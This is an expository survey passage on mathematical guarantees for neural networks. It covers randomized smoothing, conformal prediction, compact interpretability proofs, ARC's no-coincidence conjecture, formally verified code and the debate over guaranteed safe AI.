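Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p₁ is then at least 0.90. The runner-up's probability is at most 0.10, and the formula gives

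R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker within this distance could change one value by 0.64, or 100 values by 0.064 each.

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the measured probability. If 90% of the noisy copies are labeled "cat", this classifier has a flat boundary between cats and everything else, perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Moving the image a distance d toward the boundary lowers the probability of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 61% at d = 0.5 and 50% at d = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also show that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

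The theorem assumes nothing about the original network, which can be of any size or type. The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those an attacker chooses. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the noise samples were misleading, and it does not depend on how common an input is.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the user has to deploy that version. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on 500 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

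| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides details that the classifier needs. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Classifying an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1% of the time.

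The number of copies sampled also limits the radius the program can certify. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the largest radius is about 3.8σ, and a million copies raise it only to about 4.35σ.

A radius that sounds large can allow very little change per pixel. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker who changes all of them equally can move each by 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and a series of negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

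### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a set of answers instead of a single answer. It needs labeled examples that were not used to train the model. For each example, it computes a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class.

Suppose there are 999 such examples and the user wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The program uses the 900th smallest score as its threshold. For a new image, it returns every class whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set therefore contains the right class with probability at least 90%.

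This argument works for any model, and the calculation takes very little computing time. The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that any order of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. An image altered by an attacker violates this assumption, as does a gradual change in the inputs.

The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If nine in ten images are easy and one in ten is hard, the method might succeed on 95% of the easy images and only 45% of the hard ones. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's sets may contain too many classes to be useful.

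### Compact proofs from interpretability

Smoothing and conformal prediction treat the network as a black box. Compact proofs instead use knowledge of how it works internally, which researchers get from mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks.

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences. There are 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, so a network's exact accuracy can be computed by running it on all of them. With sequences of 20 numbers, there would be about 10^36, too many to run.

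In these networks, the attention layer gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. A number five larger than another gets about 480 times the weight, so the largest number dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this structure to reduce the number of cases. They proved that a network is correct on a sequence if it is correct on all related sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 5, 20, 9, 12, the checker only has to consider sequences made of 20, 12 and at most one of 5 and 9. Apart from a small factor, the work then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, regardless of the sequence's length.

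Shorter proofs also avoid checking every group of three numbers. They bound the parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

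The "mean+diff" trick uses an understanding of the network to improve a bound without extra computation. Suppose one part of a network adds 10y to a score and another subtracts 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and −10, for a lower bound of −10. If the researcher knows that the second part depends mainly on y, the proof can add that part's average for each y to the first part before taking the minimum, which removes the error.

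A mistaken interpretation lowers the proven accuracy but cannot make such a proof invalid, because the calculation assumes the worst about everything the interpretation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, and counts an explanation as good if it gives a tight bound through a short proof.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. If twenty parts each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the total is usually well below 1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 2 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. In a deep network, errors also multiply from layer to layer. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a network's matrices separately, the combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to prove anything useful about accuracy. They suspect that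 there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These are toy problems, and writing the proof required first working out how the networks solve them.

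### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A large network may have no mechanism that a person can understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, hopes that a program could still use a description of the network's structure. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states this hope as a conjecture about circuits. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that striking coincidences in mathematics have reasons.

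The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit's outputs were random, each would end in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 of these inputs to violate P. The chance that none would is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). A circuit with property P is therefore an extreme coincidence unless something in its structure explains it.

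The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, with two properties:

1. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice describes structure in the circuit, and the verifier V checks that this structure exists and makes P plausible. For example, a circuit that negates every bit has property P because an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The advice could be that each output bit is the negation of one input bit, which V can confirm by looking at the gates.

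This requires less than a proof because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether an input violates P then depends only on those 2n bits. They have 2^n patterns that end in n zeros, and each violates P with probability 2^(−n), so we expect one violating pattern, and P holds with probability about 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property, but may be unable to distinguish them from the rest. It can accept them all without breaking the second condition, because random circuits almost never leave so many bits unchanged.

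A verifier that never accepted wrongly would be a proof system for a coNP-hard problem. Given any circuit D with n inputs and one output, one can build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks x, y and z that negates z if D(x) = 0 and changes nothing if D(x) = 1. An input with z = 0 keeps its final zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here.) Short proofs of P for every such circuit would therefore imply NP = coNP.

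ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This was too easy because V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help with P because each input has only a 2^(−n) chance of exposing a violation.

No one has proved or refuted the conjecture, but there are partial results.

- *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption about reductions, the error rate among circuits without the property can be any fixed positive number instead of 1%. The verifier's running time may grow exponentially as that number shrinks. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture false, but notes that a disproof would show P ≠ NP, so it should be very hard to find.
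- *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a random reversible circuit almost never has a much smaller equivalent. This fits the idea that random circuits have no structure to point out, but it says nothing about circuits with property P.
- Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports experiments with small reversible circuits that had property P. In each case the reason was obvious from the circuit, though small circuits offer little room for a hidden one.

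ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. According to the Alignment Forum copy of the post, *A computational no coincidence principle*, the conjecture dates from 2023 and ARC had not worked on it directly for a while.

The Alignment Research Center's later work has a more practical target, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a program given a network's weights and some advice about its structure should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same computing time.

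The post illustrates the possible gain with a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to produce one failure. A program that uses the structure can estimate each probability separately with a few million runs and multiply them to get 10^(−18). This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be a trillion times higher.

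The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports an algorithm that beats random testing, on average, for networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice. It also says that someone could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no efficient program could learn anything from them beyond the network's behaviour. To address this, ARC proposes recording the structure as it forms during training.

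### Proofs about what a model wrote

Developers can often verify a language model's output instead of the model itself. A program that a model writes may have a hundred lines, while the model has billions of weights. If a proof checker accepts the program, how the model produced it doesn't matter.

Languages such as Dafny let a programmer state what a program must achieve, and a solver then checks the code against that statement. Consider a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. It starts with i = 0 and s = 0, and each round adds 1 to i and then adds i to s. The specification says that s equals n(n + 1)/2 at the end. The solver usually needs an invariant, here s = i(i + 1)/2, and checks that each round preserves it:

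i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one, as it is for circuits that have memory. A language model can propose invariants freely, because the solver rejects any that fail.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025), off-the-shelf models given formal specifications produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Two 2026 cases from earlier sections differ in what has been proved. Claude Fable 5.1's Lean proof of Liew's theorem establishes the theorem once and for all if the definitions are right. The agent-written SAT solvers of Green and colleagues have not been proved correct, so each answer needs its own certificate.

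Max Tegmark of MIT wants to apply the approach to neural networks too. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a program that works out which algorithm a small network has learned and writes it in Python. His group then used Dafny to prove that the resulting code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. The proof applies only to the code, so the user has to run the code instead of the network. Tegmark calls the result a toy example.

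Many skills have no such short program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, gives the example of a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. A proof also needs a specification, which exists for a sorting routine or a hardware module (see the section on synthesis) but hardly for medical advice. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it cannot replace safety work on general-purpose AI, partly because developers who built only verified tools would not be competitive.

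### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. Their scheme has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which says which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability

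With an insulin pump, for example, the world model consists of equations for how blood sugar responds to meals and insulin, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below a safe level. The verifier has to prove this for every sequence of meals that the world model allows.

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson replied that the world model is the missing part. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, no one could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives an example from biology. Researchers don't know what much of human RNA does, so a guarantee that depended on a full model of the body would have to wait for an enormous amount of basic science.

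This objection is independent of the hardness theorems. Imagine a verifier that settles any question about a finite design instantly.

| Objection | Would an instant verifier remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The search for a violation takes too long | Yes | Smaller components, designs that are easy to verify, certificates |
| The proof is too long to store | Yes, if the user trusts the verifier | Designs with short proofs |
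| No accurate rules exist for the surroundings | No | Experiments, cautious models that allow more outcomes than can occur |
| The starting conditions are unknown | No | Better sensors, wider ranges in the proof |
| Nobody can define the harm precisely | No | Narrower specifications |

The first two rows matter most for a chip, because its gates are known and its specification is often another circuit. An AI system that talks to people would still face the problems in the last three rows even if P equalled NP.

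Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists for any statement that follows from the chosen axioms, but it puts no limit on the proof's length, which is the obstacle in the hardness results. Defenders of guarantees sometimes cite the theorem to argue that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. This argument presupposes a world model, because the system's safety must follow from the axioms.

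In a reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provable safety, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, which makes strong guarantees more necessary. He also expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which should make those guarantees easier to produce. For self-driving cars, Omohundro wants formal models at every level and machine-checkable certificates from manufacturers. Greater mathematical ability would help find proofs, but it would not supply the missing measurements.

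Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model only has to cover effects that matter to the specification, and that where possible it should allow for more outcomes than can really occur. The pump's model can ignore the weather, for example, and let meals be larger than any real one. But if the model leaves out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar for hours, a patient who drinks can still be in danger even though the proof is valid.

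Researchers are also trying to learn world models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the process it represents. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) writes the model as a readable program so that a checker can test whether it is coherent. A coherent program can still describe the environment incorrectly, and the paper identifies this gap between model and environment as the limit on learned models.

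The scheme can make this uncertainty explicit by assigning probabilities to several world models. Suppose the verifier proves that the pump has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing if the model is right, but experts put the chance that the model is seriously wrong at 1%. The overall bound on the probability of failure is then about 1%, and a better verifier would leave that bound almost unchanged. The 1% is also an expert judgement rather than a proven figure.
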